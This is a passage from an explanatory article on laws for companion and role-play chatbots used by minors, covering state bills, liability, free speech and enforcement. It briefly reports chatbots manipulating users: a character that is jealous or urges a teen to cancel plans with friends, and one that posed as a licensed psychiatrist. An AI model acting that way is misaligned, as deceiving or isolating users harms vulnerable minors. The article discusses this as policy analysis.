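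New York bars chatbots from reusing anything personal that a minor told them more than 12 hours earlier. If a minor says during role-play on Monday that she is afraid of the sea, the chatbot may bring it up on Tuesday if the fear belongs to her character, but not if it is her own. The platform would have to work out whose fear it is, and the user may not be sure herself.

The criticism is weaker for the time limits and the rules on notifications and encouraging secrecy, since heavy use, notifications and secrecy can harm a teenager whether or not the character is part of a story. A scene can also turn into something like a relationship when someone returns to it every night for a year. A better law would probably keep those rules and replace the ban on human characters with a requirement that the chatbot step out of the story when a minor sincerely asks whether they are talking to a real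 person.

### Who answers for a character written by a user?

Most of these laws place the duties on the company. SB 243 applies to whoever makes the platform available, and New York's law applies to whoever "provides" the AI system. The company can't avoid these duties by showing that a fan wrote the character Ren.

The first version of the New York bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), would have held responsible anyone who directly or indirectly "creates or develops" a chatbot, and would have let injured people sue them. A fifteen-year-old who wrote Ren for her classmates might have become a defendant. The final law drops both provisions, so only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Removing creators seems wise, but families also lost the right to sue under the law.

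The wording of other bills leaves some doubt about whether they cover ordinary creators. The GUARD Act applies to anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available" to consumers, which is close to what a creator does by choosing the public setting. SB 1119 has similar wording, but its duties, such as age checks and daily time limits, make sense only for a company, so courts would probably apply it only to companies. The GUARD Act also creates criminal offences, so its drafters would do well to exclude ordinary creators explicitly, or limit their liability to characters they knew were dangerous.

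### Platform immunity and free speech

Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability as the publisher of information someone else provided. It doesn't protect anyone who helped create the information, even in part. A company could therefore argue strongly that it isn't liable for Ren's greeting, which his creator wrote. That argument would be harder to make if Ren later told a user to cancel plans with friends, because the company's own model would have generated the sentence.

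The company might reply that the model was only continuing what the creator and user had started. At a 2023 hearing, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect text generated by AI, but his remark was not a ruling, and the question still appears to be open. In the United States, treating a character's replies as user content could free the platform from liability. British law creates the opposite incentive, because treating them that way brings the platform under the Online Safety Act.

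This defence works less well against duties that concern the service itself. For example, a rule requiring a company to turn off midnight notifications does not hold it responsible for anything a creator wrote.

The First Amendment may be a greater obstacle. The judge in the Garcia case was not ready to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but her early ruling does not bind other courts. If they treat it as protected speech, companies will rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court in 2011 struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that games were different because players took part in the violence. The Court answered that readers had long been able to choose how a story continued.

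That reasoning seems to suit role-play well. But a video game expresses its makers' choices, and nobody at Character.AI chose to make Ren jealous. A state could also argue that it is regulating a design that encourages dependence and is not regulating ideas.

Age checks have a better chance of surviving a court challenge, at least for sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify that visitors were adults. It is much less clear whether a state could require age checks for conversations with a nonsexual character, such as a lighthouse keeper. New York's ban on outputs framed as a chatbot's "personal opinions" looks especially vulnerable, since it would cover a character's view of a book.

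### Enforcement so far

The best example of enforcement over age checks is the 5 million euro fine that Italy's data protection authority imposed on Replika's maker, Luka, in 2025. Luka had said that minors could not use Replika, but the authority found that the company had no effective way of keeping them out. Knowing little about its users' ages did not excuse Luka under European privacy law.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about how they tested their companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The orders were for a study, and in them the FTC neither accused anyone of breaking the law nor required new safeguards.

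States have gone further by suing Character Technologies. Kentucky sued in January 2026, accusing the company of subjecting children to an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" (quoted in Phillips). Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued on 1 May over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist.

Pennsylvania's claim about unlicensed medicine can succeed even if every user was an adult. Kentucky's complaint is largely about children, so it matters how many used the platform and what the company knew about them. Pennsylvania's approach would also protect a fifteen-year-old who had registered as an adult, provided the company removed the character for everybody.

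The bankruptcy complicates both cases. Bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, but states can continue actions that enforce public safety and consumer protection laws. Even if a case succeeds, collecting money from a bankrupt company can be difficult, and an order to change the product may do little once someone else owns it.

SB 243 also lets people who have suffered an injury sue for at least $1,000 per violation. SB 1119 gives children and their parents a separate right to sue, but has no minimum award. A claim for emotional harm requires that the child suffered serious distress.

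### Bans, parental controls or a duty of care?

The House of Representatives passed a package of online safety bills in June 2026 by 267 votes to 117. The package includes safeguards for minors who use chatbots but no duty of care, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced its own proposals and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

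In *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that no federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for child safety, and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments. The group argues for a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, combined with safety tests for minors and published results.

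The group also worries that teenagers will move to services with fewer safeguards. Rijo cites a count by Deepsee.io, an advertising quality firm, in which 60 percent of 4,346 companion apps had store ratings that allowed minors. A general duty would cover small apps as well as well-known ones, but a regulator would still have to find the small ones.

Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes much of what California and New York have enacted. She is against age checks for everyone, bans for all minors, content restrictions and legal time limits, and thinks lawmakers have unfairly blamed flattery by chatbots. She argues that vague definitions of harm and sweeping bans inconvenience adults and cut children off from useful tools. She prefers better parental controls, clear exemptions and specific rules for conversations about suicide. She also wants to discourage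 the misuse of fictional characters popular with children, an unusual recommendation directly relevant to character platforms.

Parental controls have critics too. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill from April 2026, would let parents set time limits and turn off notifications. Ambrose considers it flawed but approves of its emphasis on parents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, disagrees with that emphasis in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026). Controls also help least when parents don't know their child uses the platform. California's default limits sensibly address that problem because they protect children whose parents do nothing.

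For user-made characters, a duty of care has one clear advantage over New York's list, because it could treat an art teacher who makes romantic advances to a 12-year-old differently from a lighthouse keeper who hands her a spanner. But courts would often decide what was reasonable only after a child had been hurt, and there is still so little research on how these chats affect minors that both sides could dispute what a company should have foreseen. A small company might respond by simply excluding minors. Specific rules on notifications, secrecy and crisis responses would make its obligations clearer, and Congress could pass them without first settling whether a fifteen-year-old may talk to these characters.
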